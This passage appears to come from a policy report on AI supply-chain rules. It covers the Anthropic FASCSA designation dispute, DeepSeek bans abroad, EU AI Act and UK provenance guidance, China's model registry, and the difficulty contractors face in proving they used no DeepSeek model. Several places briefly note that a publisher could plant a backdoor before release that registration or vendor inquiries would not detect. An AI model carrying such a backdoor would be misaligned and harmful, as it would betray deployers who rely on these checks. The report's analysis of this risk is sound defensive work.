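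In October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The FASCSA designation remained in force while Anthropic's request was pending.

### Rules outside the United States

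Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of it becoming popular in January 2025. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices. Taiwan told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access on government computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These limits address the hosted service more directly than the American order does, and don't raise the same difficulty about text written by a DeepSeek model.

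The EU's AI Act makes suppliers pass information down the chain. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to have a written agreement that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs. Article 53's documentation duty exempts most free, open-source models unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. An insurer might therefore get no documentation for the small open-weight models it downloads, whose publishers it is least likely to know.

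Public buyers in the EU can also use voluntary model contract clauses, which the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They give a buyer contractual rights against a vendor that supplied false information, which the AI Act's documents alone may not.

British guidance is voluntary too. Under the supply chain principle in the government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI, an organisation that chooses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice in writing. This suits the insurer, which can explain why it accepted a risk even when it can't remove it. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI, with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published joint guidance on AI data that recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for training data.

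China uses a list of permitted models. Under security requirements published in 2024, a company that builds a public generative AI service on someone else's model must use one registered with the authorities. Regulators have registered Chinese models, and no leading American model is publicly known to have been approved, so in practice the rule excludes foreign suppliers without naming any. Deployers can comply easily because they only have to show that their model is on the list. Registration is mainly a check on content and does not rule out a backdoor.

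### Whether a contractor can prove compliance

A contractor under a FASCSA order has to establish that something is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present. A matching file hash can show that a product contains a DeepSeek model. No comparable check would show the insurer that 1,000 of its training examples came from a DeepSeek model, because many models and datasets have no record of origin and tests that compare weights don't detect distillation, so the insurer would have to ask its vendor.

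The vendor might not know either. Suppose the insurer has six suppliers and each has two suppliers of its own, 18 in all. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong answer about DeepSeek, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸).

The law requires only a reasonable inquiry, which the standard clause defines as one designed to uncover information the contractor already has. It doesn't require proof or an audit. This keeps the duty manageable, but a company with poor records has less to find. An insurer with a complete AI bill of materials would find the DeepSeek text and have three days to report it, while a competitor that had never asked its vendor could truthfully report nothing. Agencies could reduce this advantage by requiring contractors to ask their suppliers specific questions and keep the written answers.

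It is also unclear what counts as use. National Law Review commented after the Acronis order that contractors were left to guess what the clause prohibits. An employee who asks DeepSeek's chatbot to summarise a public document for a federal project has arguably used it in performing the contract, but an inventory of the product's components would not include that use.

### Nationality as a measure of risk

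A buyer can usually look up a supplier's nationality, which is a clear advantage of using it as a criterion. Nationality also affects whether a government could demand the supplier's data or order a backdoor.

A supplier's nationality is a much weaker guide to poor security. The breaches of Amazon's coding extension, LiteLLM and Red Hat all involved suppliers that a ban on Chinese products would have allowed. The companies in the FASCSA cases above were Swiss, Chinese and American, so the government's choices don't follow nationality closely. The DHS order leaves out Moonshot and Alibaba, although US agencies accuse them of distillation, as they do DeepSeek. The House committees want broader restrictions.

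Models also become harder to assign to one country as companies adapt each other's work. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published several models that it trained from Meta's American Llama models. A procurement officer who asked only for the vendor's country would not learn where the base model came from in either case.

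A buyer could ask instead what the supplier can still change or see after delivery, and who could compel it to do so. A downloaded Qwen model on the insurer's own machines would then rank as a smaller risk than DeepSeek's hosted service, and an American tool server that handles every letter might be a larger risk than the Qwen model. These answers are harder to check than a country of origin, and they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted before release.
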